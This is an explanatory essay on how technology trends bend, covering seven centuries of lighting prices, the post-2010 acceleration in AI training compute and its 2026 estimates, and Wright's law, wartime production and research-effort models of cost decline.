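He then guessed at similar errors for other goods, which is a much less reliable part of the study. Official figures show American real wages rising 13-fold from 1800 to 1992, while his two estimates were 40-fold and 190-fold. The economist Charles Hulten pointed out that the higher estimate implies an average income in 1800 of about $90 a year in 1991 money. Bresnahan and Gordon say such numbers "strain credulity", partly because people who get a thousand times as much light benefit far less than a thousand times as much. Their objection is to using light as a guide to living standards, and it doesn't affect his figures for the price of a lumen-hour.

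### Seven centuries of British prices

Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, applied the same approach to the United Kingdom. They divided the price of each fuel by the light it produced, then averaged across the sources in use. Prices are in year-2000 pounds.

| Year | Fuel price (pence per kilowatt-hour) | Lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour | Price of a million lumen-hours |
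|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 38 | 19 | £19,875 |
| 1500 | 26 | 22 | £11,140 |
| 1700 | 38 | 27 | £13,050 |
| 1750 | 40 | 29 | £13,690 |
| 1800 | 25 | 36 | £6,630 |
| 1850 | 20 | 190 | £1,175 |
| 1900 | 6 | 500 | £276 |
| 1950 | 10 | 11,600 | £10 |
| 2000 | 4 | 25,000 | £1.70 |

The price of light is the fuel price divided by efficiency, so the logarithmic rate at which it fell is the growth rate of efficiency plus the rate at which the fuel price fell. The next table splits the fall in each period into these two parts.

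| Period | New source | Fall in price of light per year | Change in fuel price per year | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300–1750 | none | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 1750–1800 | none | 1.5% | −0.9% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1850 | gas | 3.5% | −0.4% | 3.3% |
| 1850–1900 | kerosene, more gas | 2.9% | −2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1900–1950 | electricity | 6.6% | +1.0% | 6.3% |
| 1950–2000 | electricity | 3.5% | −1.8% | 1.5% |

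The clearest change in the trend came around 1800. The price of light fell by 0.2% a year over the previous five centuries and by 3.5% a year over the next five decades, about 16 times as fast. The price had already halved between 1750 and 1800, but about two thirds of that drop came from cheaper fuel, then mostly tallow (animal fat). Earlier prices also reflected taxes. A duty on candles added about 10% to the price of light at the start of the eighteenth century, and the price rose by nearly half between 1700 and the mid-1740s. Efficiency is a better measure of the technology, and it began to grow quickly only after 1800.

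A second speedup around 1900 is less certain. It probably happened, but was smaller than the table shows. At every other date, dividing the fuel price by efficiency gives a result within about 16% of the listed price of light, but in 1900 it gives £120 instead of £276. Candles, gas, kerosene and electricity were all in use by then, and an average of several prices need not equal the average fuel price divided by the average efficiency. With £120, the price would have fallen by 4.6% a year before 1900 and 5.0% after, so the rate would barely have changed. However, the later paper *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy* (Fouquet, 2011) supports a higher price for 1900. It lists light at £250 in 1900, £15 in 1950 and £2 in 2000, a fall of 5.6% a year until 1950 and 4.0% a year after. Nordhaus's labour prices also fell faster after 1900.

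Over the seven centuries, fuel became about ten times cheaper and lamps about 1,300 times more efficient. Efficiency accounts for nearly all of the fall in the price of light in the gas era up to 1850. From 1850 to 1900, cheaper fuel mattered slightly more than efficiency, as gas prices fell and the price of oil dropped sixfold.

The average price of lighting fuel rose between 1900 and 1950 because people were moving from cheap gas to expensive electricity, even though electricity itself was getting much cheaper. Fouquet's price for electricity in 1900 works out at about 86 pence per kilowatt-hour, while the average for all lighting energy in 1950 was 10 pence. This fall in the price of electricity was a large part of why electric light could replace gas, so the rise in the average fuel price doesn't mean that better lamps alone made light cheaper.

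### Why the average bends without jumping

In the 1820s, when gas lighting was new, gas cost about one and a half times as much as tallow per unit of energy, but a gas lamp produced twice as much light as a candle from the same energy, so gas light was only about a quarter cheaper than candlelight. By 1850, gas was half the price of tallow and the lamps had improved, so gas light cost less than a quarter as much as candlelight.

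Electric light was at first more expensive than gas light. In 1900 electricity cost about 25 times as much as gas per unit of energy and electric lamps were seven times as efficient as gas lamps, which made electric light 3.7 times as expensive. Owners of luxury homes, restaurants and theatres bought it anyway for its novelty. By 1930 electricity cost five times as much as gas and electric lamps were ten times as efficient, so electric light was half the price. Relative to gas light, its price had fallen by 6.6% a year. At a steady rate, the two would have cost the same in about 1920.

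The timing of adoption explains why the average price of light does not jump. Fouquet argues that most consumers switch only when the new source makes the service cheaper. Before then, a few buyers pay extra for some other advantage, and *The slow search for solutions* finds that these niche markets gave producers time to improve new energy sources until they could compete. Most people therefore switch soon after the new source becomes cheaper, when the saving is still small. Efficiency can jump at the changeover, as it did from gas to electricity, without a similar jump in the price of light, because the higher price of the new fuel cancels most of the gain.

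An invented example shows the effect on the average. The price of light from the old source starts at 100 and falls 1% each year, while the price of light from the new source starts at 200 and falls 6% each year. The new source's share of all light follows an S-shaped curve and reaches half when the prices are equal, after about 14 years.

| Year | Old source | New source | Share of new source | Average price | Fall per year over the previous decade |
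|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 6% | 106 | |
| 10 | 90 | 110 | 32% | 97 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 82 | 60 | 77% | 65 | 3.9% |
| 30 | 74 | 33 | 96% | 35 | 6.3% |
| 40 | 67 | 18 | 99% | 18 | 6.3% |

The average price bends from a fall of about 1% a year to one of about 6%, although neither technology ever changed its own rate. The bend comes entirely from the change in the mix. (The average briefly falls faster than 6% because the last users of the old source are still switching.)

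The same two technologies can also produce a jump. If something kept everyone on the old source until year 30, the price would then drop from 74 to 33 at once, equal to about 80 years of progress at the old rate. NHGRI's sequencing costs dropped in much the same way when its data switched to next-generation machines.

Nordhaus's own series has a jump of this kind. A week of work bought ten years of light from a filament bulb in 1990, and 52 years from a compact fluorescent lamp in 1992. That increase equals about 34 years of progress at the 1920–90 rate. The jump appears because the series switches entirely from one kind of lamp to the other, while households replaced their bulbs gradually.

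British prices at 50-year intervals could hide a jump. Annual data help only partly, because Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) uses a five-year rolling average, which makes any sudden drop look gradual. The evidence against large jumps comes mainly from the prices of competing sources around each changeover.

This mechanism requires a new technology that improves faster than the one it replaces. Figures in Our World in Data's *Light at Night* imply that candles became 0.5% more efficient a year between 1700 and 1900, and gas lamps 1.7% a year between 1800 and 1950. Electric lamps improved fivefold between 1879 and 1913, or 4.7% a year, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. But Nordhaus's figures for filament bulbs show about the same total gain from 1883 to 1990, so most of the improvement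 came early. A filament gives light because it is hot, and at any temperature it can withstand, most of its radiation is invisible infrared. Once engineers had made filaments about as hot as they could, further large gains required a different way of making light.

### LEDs and the limit on efficiency

Fluorescent lamps and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) do not have to glow with heat to produce light. In an LED, electrons moving through a semiconductor release energy directly as light. An ordinary household LED bulb now gives around 100 lumens per watt and the best give about 200, compared with the British average of 25 for all lamps in 2000.

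The price of light has not fallen along with improvements in lamp efficiency. Our World in Data puts it at £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, in pounds of 2000, while the earlier estimates for 2000 were £1.70 and £2. The comparison is rough because the newer series adjusts for inflation differently, but at the late-twentieth-century rate the price should have more than halved. Expensive electricity probably cancelled the gain from better lamps, especially since the series ends just after the European energy crisis of 2022.

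Efficiency also has a limit. The lumen weights each colour by the eye's sensitivity, which is greatest for yellowish green. A watt of pure light of that colour is defined as 683 lumens, so no lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt. White light needs other colours, to which the eye is less sensitive, so its limit is lower, around 350 lumens per watt if colours are to look reasonably natural.

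Lighting efficiency doubled almost ten times from 1800 to 1992. Starting from the fluorescent lamp of 1992, it could double only 3.3 more times before reaching the absolute limit, which applies to pure green light. At 3.5% growth a year, lamps would reach the lower limit for white light in about 2038 and the absolute limit in about 2057. A new kind of lamp can't postpone these dates, because the limits apply to the light itself. Efficiency growth must therefore slow within a few decades, and probably well before then, because the best LEDs are already more than halfway to the limit for white light.

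*Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) warns against relying on past trends in long-run forecasts of energy use, because new technologies may appear and demand may become saturated. Forecasts of the price of light also need caution because lamp efficiency has a ceiling. Once lamps are close to it, light can get cheaper only if energy or lamps do. The price of lighting fuel fell by 1.8% a year between 1950 and 2000. If it returned to that rate of decline and lamp prices did not fall, the price of light would fall only about half as fast as it did in those decades.

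## What happened to AI training compute around 2012?

Until about 2010, the computing power that developers used to train a notable AI model doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. For at least the next twelve years, it doubled about every six months. Growth sped up because developers started using many more chips for each model, not because chips started improving faster.

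*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Most modern AI models are neural networks, which contain thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts those numbers slightly each time, so training compute depends on the network's size and the number of examples it processes.

### Counting the operations

Developers often don't publish the total number of operations used in training, so researchers estimate it in one of two ways. *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at the AI company OpenAI, applies both to AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The first method counts operations. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each counted as two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as running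 the network. It went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which makes nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The second method uses the hardware. Two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second, ran for five and a half days. If they averaged a third of that peak, the total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷.

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold, though their data covered only about 15 systems. An addendum found a doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012, based on rougher estimates meant only to give the right order of magnitude.

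*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" models published since 1952. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance in performance or a notable practical use. The selection was more subjective for models from 2020 onward, which had had little time to gather citations. The researchers left out a few models with unusually little compute and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute for the rest. To get 95% intervals, they repeatedly resampled the models and multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two.

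| Start of new period | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3) | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) | 3.8 |
| 2012 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) | 3.4 |

The intervals before and after are far apart, so the change in growth rate is clear even though the researchers chose the date by judgment. Starting the new period in 2010 instead of 2012 also makes little difference. Only seven of the models date from 2010 and 2011, and they lie near the point where the two lines meet, so moving them from one line to the other barely changes either slope.

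Many histories date the change to AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. Researchers had proposed using GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and had trained a network with 100 million parameters on GPUs by 2009. In 2010, neural networks beat earlier methods at recognising handwritten digits and at a language task. Speech-recognition researchers were also turning to neural networks before AlexNet.

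The growth rate seems to have changed without a one-time jump. In 2010, the new fitted line starts about five times higher than the old one ends. That gap equals four years of progress at the old rate, but individual models typically lie a factor of ten or more above or below the line, so it could easily be due to chance.

At the old rate, compute would have grown about a hundredfold over twelve years. The fitted line for the new period rises about 60-million-fold, which puts it some 34 years ahead of the old trend by 2022. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same work, reports that compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. A doubling time of five to six months would not produce that much growth, so the figure presumably compares a small model from 2010 with the largest from 2022.

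Errors in the estimates do not necessarily affect the slope. According to the summary, the researchers often assumed that GPUs ran at 10% of their peak speed, while OpenAI usually assumed 33%. An assumption like this changes the slope if its error grows over time, but if it is wrong by the same factor every year, it only moves the whole line up or down.

### Why the two studies disagree

A doubling time of 3.4 months means about 200,000-fold growth in five years, while 5.7 months means about 1,500-fold. Most of this difference comes from the years each study covers. When Sevilla and colleagues kept only their 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months (interval 2.8 to 6.2), close to OpenAI's result.

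The training compute of their 62 models from the next four years doubled every 4.5 months. Fitting one line to both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, which can be longer than for either period alone because the level falls between them. The line for the first period ends at about 10²¹ operations and the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. Developers probably did not suddenly cut their training runs by that much. The first period ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that used an exceptional amount of compute, and a few very high points at the end of a short series tilt the line upward.

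OpenAI also deliberately chose systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, so its data describe only the best-funded projects, as AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out. That is the right sample for studying what the richest developer can do, but we can learn little from it about the typical researcher.

The 3.4-month trend stopped holding soon after it was published. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the increase would have been several hundredfold.

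### The large models of 2015

Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the largest models form a separate trend, which began with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. On their fitted lines, these models took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train at the start of 2016, over a thousand times as many as ordinary models and equal to about five years of growth at the ordinary models' rate. The large models then doubled only every 10.7 months, compared with 5.9 months for the others. Their trend was a jump followed by slower growth, and by 2022 the thousandfold lead had shrunk to about thirtyfold. If both rates continued, the lines would meet in 2027.

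The lower slope is uncertain. It is based on 19 models, and its interval is 7.9 to 25.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 7.9 months for ordinary models.

Separating the models into two groups is also partly a matter of judgment. The researchers first picked out the large models by eye, then found a threshold that reproduced their choice: 0.76 standard deviations above the average of models published around the same time, on a logarithmic scale. They name thirteen models, including the image generator DALL-E, that could reasonably belong to either group. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raises the number of large models from 20 to 32 but only lengthens their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. This small change doesn't prove that there were two trends, because a threshold will divide any scattered set of points into an upper and a lower group.

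Looking only at models that set a new record for compute avoids the classification. These records also jump around September 2015. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded, the record doubled every 7.2 months before the jump and every 7.5 months after it. Including them makes the later growth look slower. The evidence for a jump in the largest training runs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they grew more slowly afterwards.

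A sudden increase in corporate budgets could explain the jump. Rough estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar (a StarCraft-playing program from 2019) at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. If these are roughly right, some of the most expensive runs came early, and later developers used more compute partly because each unit cost less. Sevilla and colleagues suggest other reasons growth may have slowed, including the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of dividing one model among many chips, and large models that companies never disclosed.

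### Chips, budgets and training time

GPUs do many calculations in parallel, which made it practical to train neural networks large enough to beat other methods. The switch from ordinary processors to GPUs would, by itself, have caused a one-time jump in training compute, after which compute would have grown only as fast as GPUs improved. Growth stayed faster than that because larger networks kept giving better results, so developers had reason to keep spending more.

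Researchers also had to learn how to use the extra chips. According to OpenAI, most of the leading results of 2012–14 came from training on one to eight GPUs, because few researchers had the software to train on more. In 2014–16, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, but adding chips brought diminishing returns. New methods then let researchers divide the work among many more chips.

The hardware figures OpenAI published for individual systems make it possible to split the growth into its parts. VGG and Xception are image-recognition networks, and Neural Architecture Search is a program that designs networks.

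| System | Year | GPUs | Peak speed per GPU (trillion operations per second) | Days of training | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 1 |
| VGG | 2014 | 4 | 5.1 | 15 | 18 |
| Xception | 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 880 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 5,400 |

Neural Architecture Search used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet, each 2.7 times as fast, for 5.1 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, 70% of the increase in compute came from more chips, 19% from longer training and 11% from faster chips. This is an extreme case because it trained 12,800 separate networks, which are easy to spread over many chips. For Xception, half of the increase came from more chips, a quarter from faster chips and a quarter from longer training.

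Over the longer record, training compute grew because developers spent more and computing became cheaper. Compute doubled every 5.6 months, which is 4.4-fold growth a year. GPU performance per dollar grew by 40 to 50% a year, which explains about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so spending on a training run roughly tripled every year. Before 2010, compute grew at about the same rate as computing became cheaper, so budgets per model can't have grown much.

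Growth from bigger budgets and longer runs has limits that growth from better chips does not. Training time rose about fivefold between AlexNet and the two systems of 2016, and two more such increases would make a run last nearly two years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examines how long spending could keep up with OpenAI's trend. OpenAI's estimates of a few million dollars for the hardware used in the largest runs and $1 trillion a year for the world's hardware budget give a rough answer. Sustaining a 3.4-month doubling time would have required spending to grow about eightfold a year, and a single run would have used the entire $1 trillion by about 2024. If spending tripled each year instead, this would take about eleven years from 2018.

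If budgets stopped growing, compute would go back to growing only as fast as chips improve, and the increase in its growth rate would have been temporary.

### AlexNet's effect on accuracy

A change in the growth rate of training compute need not produce an equally clear change in results. AlexNet is usually considered the start of the deep-learning boom, yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no jump in accuracy equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. In the first two years of the annual ImageNet contest, every team mislabeled at least 25% of the images. In 2012, AlexNet mislabeled 16.4%, while every other team still mislabeled more than 25%.

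The size of this jump depends on how one measures accuracy. It equals three years of past progress if the error rate normally falls linearly, four if it falls exponentially, and six if its reciprocal rises linearly. The contest had existed for only two years, so nobody can say which is right. Three annual results are also too few to show whether accuracy began to improve faster after 2012.

AlexNet's training compute was also within the ordinary scatter of this data, at somewhat less than ten times the fitted value for its date. The network mattered largely because it persuaded other researchers that training bigger networks on GPUs was worthwhile. That effect appears in the slope over the following years, not in the 2012 data point.

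### How fast is compute growing in 2026?

Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, or doubling every five to six months. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports a similar figure from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. By these estimates, the faster growth that began around 2010 was still continuing about fifteen years later.

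In December 2026, the AI company Anthropic published data on its Claude models that makes the recent part of this trend less certain (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

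backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure covers all stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, considered a figure about four times lower. Nesov's estimate of the hardware fell only by half. The other factor of two comes from assuming that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of the faster 8-bit ones. Lower precision can therefore inflate the growth of training compute, as it does that of chip performance.

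Overestimates like this make the slope steeper because they affect recent models most. Developers of older models often published enough detail to check a figure, while outsiders have to guess the size and hardware of many newer models. Suppose compute seems to have grown 4.5-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, which is 8.7 doublings in total. If the 2026 estimates are four times too high and the 2022 ones are right, two of those doublings never happened, and the true doubling time is 7.2 months instead of 5.5.

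The older trend for large models stood at about 6 × 10²³ operations at the start of 2022. Doubling every 5.6 months would have brought it to about 5 × 10²⁶ by the middle of 2026, while doubling every 10.7 months would have brought it to about 2 × 10²⁵. A typical Claude model of 2026 used at most a fifth of the first figure. That casts doubt on the six-month doubling time for leading models, but it doesn't establish a slowdown, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of one company's models, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

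Training compute has become a poor guide to how capable a model is. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's release of its loss curves, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. If so, the trend in training compute could flatten while models kept improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a speedup in capabilities to April 2024, and Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) finds that OpenAI's models have been improving at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026. None of the compute estimates shows a change in growth rate at either date.

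Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and generating training data. The studies of training compute miss these uses because they count only the final run. Total capacity is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

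That growth may slow too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so leading companies can still grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that this will become harder within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how fast the world builds chips and data centres. In 2018, OpenAI argued that absolute limits were still far away, citing a total world hardware budget of $1 trillion. Yearly investment in AI is already approaching that amount.

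## Why do technology trends bend?

Training compute grew faster after about 2010 because developers began to spend more on each model every year. Other bends may have similar causes. If progress depends on how much people produce or how much research they do, a trend plotted against time will bend whenever production or research starts to grow at a different rate, even if the relationship between these and progress stays the same.

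### Wright's law

Wright's law takes its name from the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In symbols, the law is

*c* = *c*₁*X*^(−*b*)

where *c* is the cost of a unit, *X* is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), and *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so an exponent *b* of 0.3 means a 19% fall per doubling. Taking logarithms gives

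ln *c* = ln *c*₁ − *b* ln *X*

If cumulative production *X* grows at rate *g*, cost falls at rate *bg*. When the growth rate of *X* changes from *g*₁ to *g*₂, the slope of the line of cost against time changes by a factor of *g*₂/*g*₁, whatever the value of *b*. The line of cost against cumulative production stays straight. Similarly, the bend in DNA sequencing costs mostly disappears when cost is plotted against output.

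The bend is gradual because cumulative production, *X*, includes everything made in the past. Suppose production has grown at a logarithmic rate of 10% a year for a long time, then starts to grow at 30% a year. At that point, *X* equals ten years of current output, so one year of faster production adds little to it. After *t* years, *X* is growing at a rate of 0.3/(1 + 2*e*^(−0.3*t*)).

| Years after the change | Growth of cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per year | Cost | Cost on the old trend |
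|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 14% | 4.3% | 93 | 94 |
| 5 | 21% | 6.2% | 79 | 86 |
| 10 | 27% | 8.2% | 55 | 74 |
| 20 | 30% | 9.0% | 23 | 55 |

After two years, the cost is about 1% below the old trend, too little to notice in most data. In the long run, the cost follows the line it would have followed if its trend had bent sharply five and a half years after production did. Anyone who fits two straight lines to a long record will therefore date the break several years too late.

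A jump in production, by contrast, causes a temporary bend in cost. If output doubled overnight and then went back to growing by 10% a year, *X* would eventually be twice as large as on the old path, and cost would be 19% lower. That gain equals about seven years of past progress, but more than 40% of it would take longer than seven years to arrive.

Costs also fall more slowly when a market stops growing. If production grew by 30% a year and then levelled off, the annual fall in cost would slow from 9% to about 2% within ten years, even though each doubling of cumulative production would still cut the cost by 19%.

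### Why steady growth hides the cause

Wright's law competes with a simpler description, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year regardless of production. Researchers often call this description Moore's law, even for technologies other than chips. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that the two are indistinguishable when production grows steadily. Suppose cost falls at rate *μ* and cumulative production grows at rate *r*:

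ln *c* = ln *c*₀ − *μt*

ln *X* = ln *X*₀ + *rt*

Solving the second equation for *t* and putting the result into the first gives

ln *c* = constant − (*μ*/*r*) ln *X*

This is Wright's law with an exponent of *μ*/*r*. The derivation doesn't require either trend to cause the other, so two unrelated trends would fit Wright's law equally well as long as both were steady.

Real data come close to this. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reports that the cost of solar panels fell by 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew by 31.8% a year, both in logarithmic terms. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of 0.381, compared with 0.380 when the exponent is estimated directly from cost and production.

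The same table shows how misleading such an exponent can be. The cost of neoprene rubber fell by 2.1% a year while cumulative production grew by only 1.5% a year. Taken literally, the estimated exponent of 1.45 means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 63%. More likely, much of the fall had other causes, or the estimate of production before the data began was wrong.

Production usually fluctuates from year to year, but adding up past output smooths out the fluctuations. This makes cumulative production harder to distinguish from the passage of time than annual production is. If annual production grows by 10% a year on average with random variation, the growth rate of cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as that of annual production.

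In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They repeatedly fitted each formula to the earlier part of a record and used it to forecast the rest. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. For all the formulas in the final comparison, the square root of the error in log cost grew by roughly 0.025 with each further year of the forecast. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

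A formula that represents economies of scale, using yearly instead of cumulative production, did worse over short horizons. This suggests that past production matters in addition to the current size of factories. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Both trends were so steady that the data could not show how much of the fall in cost to assign to each.

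Wright's law was again only slightly better than Moore's law in the later test on 51 technologies, even though the forecaster knew future production. Assuming that solar panel production kept growing at its past rate, Wright's law implied that costs would fall by 12.09% a year, and Moore's law implied 12.13%.

These near ties do not show that production is unimportant. Nagy and colleagues point out that if solar production suddenly began to grow faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's law. Their database did not contain enough such cases to test the difference. Forecasts made while production grows steadily are a poor guide to which law will hold after a bend.

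Some evidence goes against Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites work by Christopher Magee and colleagues, who found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. However, they measured experience by the number of patents per year, which is a rough proxy for production.

### When falling costs raise production

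Even if cost and production bend together, production may not be the cause. Cheaper products sell better, so a fall in cost can increase production. Suppose outside inventions cut the cost of a product by 3% a year, the price follows, and every 1% fall in price raises sales by 3%. Production then grows by 9% a year. Fitting Wright's law would give an exponent of one third, or a 21% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, even though making more units has no effect on cost.

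If the outside inventions then speed up and cut the cost by 9% a year, production will start to grow by 27% a year. Both trends bend, and the exponent eventually settles at one third again. The order of events could help show whether production drives cost, because the cost line would then bend gradually after production speeds up, whereas here it bends first. That difference is hard to see in yearly data with some noise.

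Causation can also run both ways. A model by William Nordhaus, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use to explain the problem, combines the two effects. Let outside progress lower cost at rate *a*, let demand grow at rate *d* for reasons unrelated to price, and let each 1% fall in price raise sales by *ε*%. When production grows steadily,

rate of fall in cost = (*a* + *bd*)/(1 − *bε*)

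The denominator represents feedback, in which lower costs raise sales and higher sales lower costs further. With *b* = 0.3 and *ε* = 2, it equals 0.4, so any change in *a* has two and a half times its direct effect in the long run. If outside progress speeds up by one percentage point a year, costs eventually fall 2.5 points a year faster. A modest change in the causes can therefore produce a much larger bend. (The formula holds only while *bε* is below 1. Above that, growth keeps speeding up and never settles at a steady rate.)

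### Production during the Second World War

Researchers can separate these effects only if production changes unevenly over time and for reasons unrelated to cost. American military production during the Second World War nearly meets both conditions. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, and an official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production then levelled off and fell, so cumulative production did not simply rise in step with time.

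Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped steeply by the following spring. The hours of labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously, even as monthly output shrank. Accumulated experience seems to explain this decline in labour better than large-scale production does.

Lafond and colleagues used three datasets. The first covers labour per unit in 152 monthly series for ships, aircraft and vehicles, with some series from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for War Department contracts. For each dataset, they modelled the change in log cost as a constant monthly rate plus an exponent times the change in log cumulative production. The constant rate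 represents progress that would have happened regardless of production.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Growth of cumulative production per month | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Share of the fall credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 6.6% | 20.1% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 7% | 46% |

On average, experience accounts for about half of the fall in cost. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

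This is better evidence that production lowers cost than any number of steady trends, but the 50% figure is rough. The labour data give the largest share to experience, but they leave out machinery. Peter Thompson's earlier study of Liberty cargo ships found that labour productivity rose mostly because shipyards had more equipment. The contract data are the least reliable. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the War Department have its own rate of outside progress, the effect of experience disappeared, though the margin of error was wide. Other assumptions about how much factories had produced before the war also tended to lower experience's share, to as little as about 30%.

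The researchers could not separate the effects of practice on the factory floor from those of research, because they had no monthly research data for each product. Products also differed greatly in how much they responded to experience. In the contract data, prices rose for the branch that bought common goods such as clothing, which factories had already made in large quantities before the war. The researchers left that branch out of the main estimate.

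If only part of the fall in cost depends on production, a change in production growth bends the trend less. In the earlier example, cost fell by 3% a year while production grew by 10%. Suppose half of that fall came from outside progress. When production growth triples, the half that depends on production rises from 1.5% to 4.5% a year, and the other half stays at 1.5%. Cost then falls by 6% a year instead of 9%, so the slope ratio is two instead of three.

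### Research effort

Some technologies improve long before anyone produces them in large numbers, so economists also relate progress directly to research. Let *A* be the level of a technology and *R* the research effort. A common form of the relation, associated with the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of *A* = *αR*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

The constant *α* measures how effective research is. The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent *β* measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as the technology improves.

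Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate *n*. For *A* to grow at a steady rate too, the right-hand side must stay constant. Its logarithm changes at rate *λn* − *β* × (growth rate of *A*), so this must be zero, which gives

long-run growth rate of *A* = *λn*/*β*

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, while the amount of research affects only the level. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes the growth of whole economies in the same way.

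Many economic models instead assume that *β* is zero, which means that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant rate, and adding researchers permanently raises that rate. This assumption doesn't hold for computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

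In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues got this figure by adding up research spending by chipmakers and equipment suppliers and dividing it by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number grew by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by 35% a year. If *β* had been zero, transistor growth would have risen to more than 600% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's research give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold, which still rule out a *β* of zero.

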